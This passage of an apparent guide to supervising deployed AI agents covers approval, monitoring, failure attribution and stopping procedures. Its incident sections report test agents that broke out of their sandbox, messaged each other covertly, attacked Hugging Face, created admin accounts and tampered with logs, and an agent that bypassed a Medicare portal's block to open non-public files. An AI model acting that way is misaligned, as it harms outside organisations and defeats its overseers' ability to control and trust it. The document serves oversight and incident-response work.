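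The survey relies on what developers said about themselves, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample. But people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures may well be higher.

### Supervision or neglect?

Anthropic interprets its usage data as showing that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring approval for every action would slow people down without making them safer. Anthropic also has some evidence that experienced users' trust in the agent is justified. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

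The rise in interruptions could have other causes, as Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting their settings. Users who no longer receive approval requests can't correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Users with 750 sessions in a few months are unusually keen, and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

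The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason to worry. It found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate with other safeguards or closer scrutiny of the remaining requests. Greater autonomy tended to go with less scrutiny of requests, and it was not associated with any of the safeguards in the survey. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Although 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, they intervened mostly because it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. About a third had intervened over a risky or destructive command.

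Users may also approve some actions out of tiredness rather than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Many tools do this by offering a "don't ask again" button, so a user who clicks it in a moment of impatience after the thirtieth request grants a standing permission. In CodeBuddy, approvals for file changes expire at the end of the session, but approvals for commands can be permanent.

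Both descriptions probably fit some users. Watching and interrupting can work well for a programmer, who can test the code and return to an earlier version if it is bad. It works much less well for refunds, because the agent pays within seconds and an employee watching the conversations will usually notice a wrong payment only after the money has gone. For the few refunds that matter most, the shop needs approval beforehand, and it needs to know whether that approval actually stops wrong payments.

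### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change an action (the override rate). Very short response times or a very low override rate may mean that people approve everything. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

These figures are easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refund requests are wrong. A careful employee who rejects 18 of them, and 10 good ones by mistake, has an override rate of 2.8%. A colleague who rejects 28 requests at random has the same rate but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones. Response times are better at exposing the worst cases, since nobody can read a complaint in two seconds. But a response time of four minutes doesn't prove careful review, because the employee may have been on the phone for three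 of them.

Seeded test cases avoid this problem. The shop adds invented requests that the employee ought to refuse, such as a refund for an order that arrived undamaged, and counts how many she catches. The enforcement point has to identify and discard these requests so that no money moves if she approves one. Anthropic's experiment used this method, and its 13.6% figure is much more informative than the 97% approval rate because the testers' answers could be checked against known correct ones.

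The method is slow. If the shop adds one false request each working day and an employee catches 45 of the first 60, her measured rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 63% to 84%. Rationing approvals makes this harder, because employees who see five requests a day instead of 50 would soon start looking for the false one. A shop with few approvals would have to add false requests less often and combine the results of several employees.

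Anthropic planted commands once to measure reviewers, but did not test whether planting them regularly makes people more careful. IMDA likewise gives no evidence that tracking override rates or response times improves decisions, although these measures may still help a manager notice that an employee has stopped reading.

### Approving plans instead of steps

A person can also approve the agent's plan before it starts. For the sofa, the agent might propose to check the photo against the order, refund $640 to the original card and arrange a collection. The employee then sees the whole case and makes one decision, and she can edit the plan as well as accept or refuse it.

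People seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of actions. However, a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Anthropic reports no test with dangerous steps planted in plans, so we can't tell from these figures whether people are better at spotting danger there.

An approved plan also helps only if the agent follows it. If the photo turns out to show a different sofa, the plan no longer fits, and the agent should ask for approval again. The enforcement point can partly ensure this by blocking any payment that differs from the one in the approved plan.

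Another option is to ask for confirmation partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end. That preference doesn't establish that they caught more mistakes.

Users could instead write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The users' own rules blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of them when the agent asked. The study tested people without a software background, who wrote the rules in plain language. A shop should therefore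 have people who can test the rules before the agent goes live write the agent's limits, rather than the employee who approves refunds.

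## What has to be monitored while an agent runs?

Employees can approve only a small share of an agent's actions, so the shop also needs a way to notice mistakes in the rest. Fraud teams already monitor their models in live use, and the shop can take some of the same measurements.

### What a fraud team watches

A fraud team checks that each score arrives in time, because a customer won't wait long for a payment to clear. It also compares incoming payments with the ones in the training data and calculates the model's accuracy once the labels arrive. Since labels can take weeks, a change in the payments is often the first sign that the model is getting worse.

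A common measure of such a change is the population stability index. The team divides the values of a feature, such as payment amount, into bins. For each bin, it compares the share of recent payments (actual share, *a*) with the share in a reference period (expected share, *e*). The index is the sum over all bins of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

Suppose half of all payments used to be under $50, and now 70% are. The population stability index is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.067 + 0.102, which is about 0.17. A rise in one bin can't cancel out a fall in another, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so 0.17 would be worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, such as a sale that brings in many small purchases.

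The shop could calculate the same index for its refunds, but the index can stay flat while the agent pays the wrong person. Suppose two customers bought the same $120 lamp, and one of them reports that hers arrived broken. The agent opens the other customer's case by mistake and refunds him. The amount is the same as in the correct refund, so the index doesn't change. The agent responds quickly, and the refund service reports success. The payment even passes the policy enforcement point, because it goes to the original card for the order in the open case.

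If the mistake had changed the amount, the index would still hardly have moved. When one refund in 1,000 is counted in the wrong bin, the shares go from 50/50 to 50.1/49.9 and the index rises to 0.000004. The shop also makes too few refunds for a reliable daily index. With ten equally likely bins and 50 refunds a day, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.2.

### What goes into a trace

A tool call can succeed and still be wrong. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that schedules medical appointments. A patient asks it to move an appointment, but to keep the old one until it has confirmed a new time. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a new one, so the patient is left without an appointment. Every tool call returns a success code, so a program that scans the logs for errors may find nothing wrong.

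In another of their examples, an agent handles expense claims. It reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim, and each step finishes normally. But the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it.

To detect either mistake, an operator needs to know what the user asked for, what the agent read and in what order it acted. The trace has to contain all of this. For the lamp refund, it might include these fields:

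| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step number | Run 78421, step 3 | Puts the steps in order, even if several agents share a case |
| Versions | The model, instructions and returns policy in use | Shows whether the fault began with a change |
| Input | The customer's message and the order record | Shows what information the agent had |
| Tool call | Refund service, order number, $120, original card | Shows what the agent tried to do |
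| Result | Success code and payment reference | Shows what the service did |
| Permission decision | Allowed under rule 5 | Shows which limit applied |
| Stated reasoning | "The photo shows a broken lamp" | Suggests an explanation |
| State afterwards | Case status and the day's refund total | Lets engineers reconstruct the situation |

Wang and colleagues also propose recording signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, since a low probability can indicate a guess. A company that rents access to a model on someone else's servers usually can't see most of these signals.

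Agents produce far more records than anyone can read. IMDA recommends giving priority to monitoring risky actions, such as payments and database changes. It also recommends storing logs so that nobody can delete the record of a failed run.

### Checks on the conversation, the tool call and the outcome

The shop can look for the wrong lamp refund in several places. In the conversation, the customer with the broken lamp may write again to ask where her money is. At the tool call, a program can compare the customer who wrote with the owner of the order and stop the payment if they differ, but only if somebody thought of this mistake in advance. A nightly comparison of refunds with complaints comes too late to stop the payment, but it would show that someone who never complained has received $120, and it can find such refunds whatever caused them.

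Fixed thresholds are the simplest kind of alarm. IMDA suggests an alert when an agent tries to access something without permission, or repeats a tool call too often within a set time. A rule can also cover the order of calls. When asked to reschedule, the medical agent would need a confirmed new appointment before it could cancel the old one.

Anomaly detection learns what ordinary runs look like and flags those that differ. If a refund agent usually makes six tool calls and suddenly makes forty, it may be stuck in a loop or handling a complicated order. The method misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If an agent has always accepted sightseeing tours as conference activities, accepting another tour won't look unusual.

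A second language model could probably recognise that a sightseeing tour isn't a conference activity. This reviewer model receives the expense, the policy and the proposed action, and checks whether they are consistent. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both use the same underlying model, and a fraudster's message that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. The shop can make the reviewer more independent by giving it only the company's own records, but then the reviewer can't check whether the agent did what the customer wanted.

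In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues argued that agents fail in too many different ways for a single detection method to work. Their 2026 survey still lists separate methods for each type of failure but names a unified detector as a research goal.

Current detectors are not very good at predicting failure partway through a run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed detectors the start of each recorded run, then progressively more of it, and measured how often they rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.818 on 376 software engineering runs. On 660 runs from tau-bench, which simulates customer service, the best average was 0.645. Even when detectors saw complete runs, the best score on tau-bench was only 0.665, so seeing only part of a run was probably not the main problem.

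### Before or after the action

Checking an action before it runs delays it, but an alert afterwards may come too late. In a small experiment on this in their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 32 tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, and ran each task three times. They planted a mistake, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping the policy check, in 72 of the 96 runs. Every order update left a permanent record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it later but couldn't erase the change from the record.

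| When the agent got help | Correct final result | No unsafe action | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.0 |
| After the run had failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| During the run, when a monitor detected a mistake | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| During the run, with the faulty step identified | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.2 |

Repairing failed runs corrected almost all of the final results but did not make the runs safer. Interrupting the agent helped because it kept the first mistake from leading to others. In the runs that remained unsafe, the agent took an irreversible action before the monitor's next check. Only a check before the action could have prevented it. Identifying the faulty step saved some work but repaired only two more runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

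The shop can check payments and messages that promise money before they go out, and review the order lookups later, so it doesn't need to delay everything.

The monitor in the experiment found all 72 mistakes and raised no false alarms in the 24 correct runs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because 24 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 12% (the 95% upper bound). Three quarters of the runs also contained a mistake, a higher failure rate than a business would accept from an agent in regular use.

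### Ten harmful actions in a million

When harmful actions are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise 9 or 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, employees will spend over 830 hours finding those 9 or 10 actions.

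At 2,000 actions a day, the refund agent would take 500 days to reach a million. The shop's employees would get about 20 false alerts a day and a real one every seven or eight weeks. They could easily tire of these alerts, as reviewers tire of approval requests.

Fraud teams have a milder form of this problem. If 5,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, the same detector finds 4,750 of them and raises 9,950 false alerts, so about one in three alerts is real. The shop also gets less feedback than a fraud team, so it would have to check a random sample of unflagged actions to estimate how many harmful ones the detector misses. With ten harmful actions in a million, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

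The shop can reduce false alerts by monitoring only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If the shop's agent has the same rate, and all ten harmful actions are among those 8,000 calls, the detector raises about 80 false alerts instead of 10,000.

A second detector can also reduce false alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 100 false alerts and nine true ones remain from the original million actions. But two language models given the same conversation will probably make some of the same mistakes, so more false alerts would remain.

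The response can also depend on how serious the alert is. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review and pausing the agent for higher-priority ones.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a real alert, someone has to find out where the run went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took the three experts 84 hours, or almost half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

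Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same errors. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

Later methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an open language model read the trace. It then uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading), rather than an answer from it, to train a smaller model that ranks the steps. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), also uses internal activations. It learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step, although the researchers used some marked runs to tune it. The table shows how often several methods found the faulty step on Who&When.

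| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The small difference between ReCast and SOAP means little because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs, with about 29 for the hand-built system. Zhao and colleagues report a similar best result of 45.2% on the automatically generated systems. All of these methods still name the wrong step more often than the right one.

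The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, then goes wrong again while trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the failed recoveries instead of step 12. SOAP therefore raises the score of an earlier step if suspicious later steps depend heavily on it.

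Wang and colleagues show that language models become less accurate at finding the faulty step as the number of steps in a trace grows. They suggest first narrowing down the trace with a method that takes less compute. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests such a filter with six existing methods and reports a 7.7% improvement in finding the right step.

ReCast scored much higher, 91.4%, on a newer benchmark called Who&When Pro, but Jin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. A random guess is also right 25.7% of the time there, so the runs must be much shorter. A company might get closer to 91.4% by training on many failures from its own agent, but experts would have to label them first.

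For now, these methods are more useful for giving an engineer a shortlist of steps to check than for picking out the right one. On one set of 85 runs, ReCast's first choice was right only 35.7% of the time, but its top five included the right step 78.0% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about whether every failure has a single cause. The benchmark MP-Bench allows several causes per failure, on the grounds that attribution can be inherently ambiguous. Wang and colleagues reply that choosing the earliest decisive step removes most of the ambiguity, and that multiple answers may largely reflect the labelers' uncertainty. Even correctly identifying the cause doesn't determine the repair. When the refund service rejected a payment because of a wrong field name, the shop could have corrected the policy step or made the service accept both names.

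### The cost and privacy of traces

Reviewing short actions is fairly cheap. Kang and Wang paid $0.0105 each time a model judged an answer. At that price, reviewing all of the refund agent's 2,000 daily actions would cost $21 a day.

Monitoring long runs can take much more computation. If a run has 50 steps of 500 words each and the reviewer model rereads the whole trace after every step, it reads about 640,000 words, compared with 25,000 if it reads the trace once at the end. The shop could show the reviewer only the latest step, but the reviewer might then miss a contradiction with an earlier one. For example, it couldn't tell that the medical agent was cancelling an appointment the patient had asked to keep.

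Traces also contain a lot of personal information. Unlike a fraud model's log, a refund trace includes whatever the customer wrote, perhaps with her address and a photo of her living room. If an internal agent works with salary records, anyone who can open its traces may see salaries they aren't allowed to look up directly. The shop therefore has to restrict access to the traces as carefully as access to the original records, and consider what it sends to an outside monitoring service.

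IMDA recommends telling users how a company collects, stores and uses their data. This is harder if nobody can delete the logs. The shop can replace names and addresses with codes and store the key separately, so that it can delete the key later. If each customer always gets the same code, an investigator can still see that the person who complained was not the person who got the money. Codes work less well for free text, because a customer may mention an illness or a divorce while explaining why she wants to return a sofa.

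According to Wang and colleagues, more companies now run open models on their own computers because they worry about data security. This lets them keep the traces inside the company and record the model's internal signals.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. IMDA recommends monitoring this reasoning as well as the conversation and the tool calls. The reasoning can reveal a mistake before the agent acts on it. If the refund agent writes that it will skip the photo because the customer seems honest, a reviewer can stop the refund.

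But the model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and it may not describe what led to the action. It can also be false, as when the agent writes that the photo shows a broken lamp but the trace contains no call that opened the photo. Investigators should therefore compare the reasoning with the tool calls and their results, which the surrounding software can record regardless of what the model writes.

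A model's internal state can also contain information that its answers leave out. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) compared small models' answers with the results of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of a set of failed runs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples. The models were also judging recorded runs, so the study doesn't directly test whether models explain their own actions honestly.

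Reasoning that looks harmless is weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals a problem, because the model may have left the problem out. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, so operators can't assume that newer models' reasoning will be as informative as older models'. Operators who rely on stated reasoning should test it again with each new model by planting known mistakes and counting how many the reasoning reveals.

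## How is an agent stopped, and can its actions be undone?

When monitoring reveals a mistake, the shop has to keep the agent from repeating it and repair the damage already done.

A fraud team deals with a bad model by rolling it back, which means returning the deployed system to an earlier version. Suppose a bank releases version 8 of its fraud model on Monday and discovers on Wednesday that it blocks too many honest customers. The team switches back to version 7, which scores every payment from then on. The payments blocked on Monday and Tuesday stay blocked, but many of those customers will have paid again.

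The shop can roll back its refund agent too, by restoring last week's instructions. If the new instructions led the agent to pay 40 refunds it should have refused, the rollback will prevent more such refunds but won't recover the money already paid.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the shop can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a second action can offset the first, and irreversible if neither is possible.

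| Mistake by the refund agent | Type | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an open case as resolved | Reversible | Reopen the case |
| Orders an unnecessary replacement lamp | Reversible until the lamp ships, then compensable | Cancel the order, or collect the lamp |
| Refunds the wrong customer | Compensable | Ask for the money back |
| Promises a discount that no policy allows | Compensable | Honour the promise, or apologise and correct it |
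| Reveals a customer's address to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the customer |

Compensation often depends on someone else's cooperation. A customer who received $120 by mistake may refuse to return it, and going to court would cost more than that. When the shop doesn't know the recipient, it is safer to treat a payment as irreversible, as IMDA does. A company that overpays an employee's expense claim has a better chance of recovering the money, because it can correct the next claim.

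An action's type also depends on what other systems do in response. Reopening a case restores the database, but if the shop's software sends an e-mail whenever a case closes, the customer has already read that her complaint is settled. The team should therefore classify an action together with everything it triggers.

### Backups, delays and compensating transactions

Suppose the shop backs up its order database every midnight, and at 3 p.m. the agent overwrites 30 records with wrong values. Restoring the backup would repair those records but erase 15 hours of genuine orders. A log that stores the old value next to each new one lets the shop repair those 30 records without losing the new orders. An agent that can delete a database, as Replit's did, must not have access to the backups. Restoring a backup also cannot bring back money or messages that have left the company.

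Delayed execution holds an action for some time before it takes effect. If the refund agent pays 10 refunds an hour and the shop holds each for 30 minutes, about five refunds are waiting at once, and the shop can cancel them without having to ask customers to return the money. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake within those 30 minutes, so a shop that relies on a nightly comparison of refunds with complaints would have to hold payments for up to a day. Few customers would object, since card refunds often take days to arrive, but the agent must not tell them that the money has already been sent.

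A compensating transaction is an action, planned in advance, that offsets an earlier one. Software engineers use it when a task involves several systems that no single database controls, such as those of a shop, a bank and a courier. Each step has its own compensation, and if the task goes wrong, a program runs them in reverse order.

In the lamp case described earlier, the agent refunded $120 to a customer who had not complained. The sequence might look like this:

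| Step | What the agent did | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marked his order as refunded | Remove the mark |
| 2 | Paid $120 to his card | Ask for the money back and record when it arrives |
| 3 | E-mailed him that the refund was on its way | Send a correction |

The program starts with step 3 and notifies him of the mistake. It then requests the money, and removes the mark from his order only after he has repaid. If it removed the mark first, the policy enforcement point would no longer be able to detect that he had received a refund, and he could claim another $120. The customer whose lamp really broke gets her refund as a new transaction.

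A fixed program should run these steps, because the agent that misread the case may misread it again. The program also needs a reference number for each compensation, so it doesn't request the money twice if it crashes and restarts. If a compensation fails, an employee has to take over.

An agent should also take the reversible steps first and leave the irreversible ones until it has confirmed that the others worked. The medical scheduling agent described earlier did the opposite by cancelling the old appointment first.

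### The stopping procedure

Repairs achieve little while the agent is still making the same mistake. A complete stop has six steps:

1. **Halt new runs.** The shop sends incoming complaints to employees instead of the agent.
2. **Interrupt running ones.** The software ends each run after its current tool call. Someone then checks whether that call succeeded, since the refund service may have paid without the agent receiving the answer.
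3. **Revoke credentials.** The enforcement point refuses every call from the agent, and the shop cancels its tokens.
4. **Find sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** The agent may have started helpers with their own credentials, or scheduled a task for tomorrow morning.
5. **Preserve traces.** The team copies the logs, the agent's memory and the list of unfinished actions before it restarts or deletes anything.
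6. **Notify those affected.** They may be customers, the payment company or another firm whose systems the agent used.

An engineer working alone at night should probably start with the credentials, because one change at the enforcement point stops every payment, even from a run that nobody has found yet. This can leave a task half done. For example, a courier may be on the way to collect a sofa whose owner hasn't been refunded. The shop can use its list of compensations to clean this up.

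None of these steps should depend on the agent complying, since it may not follow an instruction to stop. Stopping a single agent also requires it to have its own identity.

### How much an agent does before it stops

When something goes wrong, an agent keeps acting until the team detects the problem, decides what to do and cuts off the agent's access. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and the team needs 10 minutes to detect the problem, 15 to decide and 5 to cut off access, the agent takes 20 × 30 = 600 actions. If the team can't revoke the agent's credentials and they expire 60 minutes after the decision, the agent continues for 85 minutes and takes 1,700 actions.

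| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Cut off | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can revoke credentials | 10 min | 15 min | 5 min | 600 |
| Credentials can only expire, after 60 minutes | 10 min | 15 min | 60 min | 1,700 |
| Credentials can only expire, after 15 minutes | 10 min | 15 min | 15 min | 800 |
| An alert pauses the agent automatically | 10 min | 0 | 5 min | 300 |
| Nobody is on duty for 8 hours | 10 min | 480 min | 5 min | 9,900 |

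Only some of these actions will be wrong, and the refund agent is much slower. At 2,000 actions a day, it would take about 42 actions in half an hour, perhaps one of them a refund. A company with many agents has to add up their rates.

An automatic pause saves the most time but also reacts to false alarms. At the earlier estimate of about 20 false alerts a day and five minutes to check each one, the refund agent would be paused for about 100 minutes a day. A shop can accept that because complaints can wait. A bank could not hold up every card payment for that long, so its fraud team would need a simpler model or set of rules to take over during a pause.

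### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems, to learn which safeguards they need. In July 2026, agents in such a test escaped from their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might have material that would help with the test. METR, an AI safety research organisation, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave each other messages.

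A technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and notices forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but the on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders discover that agents have taken over a shared service, shut it down and revoke the agents' credentials |
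| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company then used agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers, and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

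OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about its own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used a talk by the company to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began.

OpenAI had received warnings weeks before, so detection was only part of the problem. The staff on call on June 27 connected the alert to the test and let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of messages another team had seen in May. Their repair closed the route they knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

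Even on July 19, responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An agent taking 20 actions a minute would take 6,680 during that delay.

Revoking known credentials may not be enough. In the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different model had found key material left behind by the earlier ones and used it to give themselves administrator access. In such a case, the company has to replace the keys that issue credentials as well as the credentials. Copies of the model were also hard to find. OpenAI's staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by July 23, but on July 29 the company found and stopped one more version.

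Investigators could not trust the agents' records without checking them either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake. A company should therefore store its traces where its agents have no write access.

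OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The two limits still add up to an hour, long enough for 1,200 actions at 20 a minute. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

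OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company improved the monitor with hindsight to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so it may do less well with a different kind of attack. OpenAI also asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

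### Pausing and restarting

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training of new models, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The attack was one reason. Another was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

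In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time, OpenAI tested its repairs before restarting. Teams of agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

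That is a better basis for a restart than the one in July, when OpenAI had mainly closed the routes it knew about. Still, OpenAI claims only that it found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood reported on October 22 that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

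### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It tried to get data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the files included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

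The breach happened on June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, describes the response using e-mails and text messages that the government released on November 23.

| Days after the breach | Event |
|---|---|
| 54 (August 12) | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
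| 83 (September 10) | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia |
| 84 (September 11) | Services Australia's security staff read the e-mail |
| 88 (September 15) | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 92 (September 19) | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Neither organisation noticed the breach when it happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past runs and discovered the breach. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have found out without the company's e-mail.

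OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Its message went to a mailbox for security tips from the public and went unread for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with incomplete information.

By September there was apparently no agent left to stop, but Services Australia still needed to know about the flaw in the portal before it could close the portal. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 88 days could have used it, perhaps with worse intentions.

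The review was possible because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. A shop with one refund agent would have far less data to search, but it would still need to have kept traces of the agent's runs.

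The Australian minister responsible for the portal asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review and announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not released the full review, so outsiders still can't tell why its systems missed the breach.

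### Laboratory agents and business agents

A refund agent with three tools and a $200 limit is unlikely to behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked those agents to break into software and had switched off safeguards that its commercial products use. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype trained to be persistent. It also faced tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These incidents don't show how often a refund agent would exceed its authority.

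The Medicare case is closer to ordinary office work, since the agent was only looking for statistics. A company's own research agent could also try to get around a refusal. But the Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the case shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common in business.

The slow human response is more relevant to other companies, because it had little to do with how capable the models were. Staff saw an alert and let the test continue, one team's observation did not reach another, and a warning sat in a mailbox. Knight Capital's staff similarly missed their warning e-mails. A company with one engineer on call could easily make the same mistakes. It could also find someone else's agent on its website, as Services Australia did, so somebody should read its security mailbox every day.

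The shop can hold a drill to measure how fast it would respond. A manager plants a harmless fault in a test copy of the refund agent without telling the engineers when, and times how long they take to detect it, decide what to do and cut off access. She then checks whether any sub-agent or scheduled job is still running. If the response takes 90 minutes instead of the 30 the shop assumed, an agent limited to 10 refunds an hour of $200 each could pay out $3,000 before it stops, rather than $1,000. Until the engineers get faster, the shop could cut the limit to three refunds an hour, which would reduce the possible loss to about $900.

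## When does a changed agent need new approval, and how is it retired?

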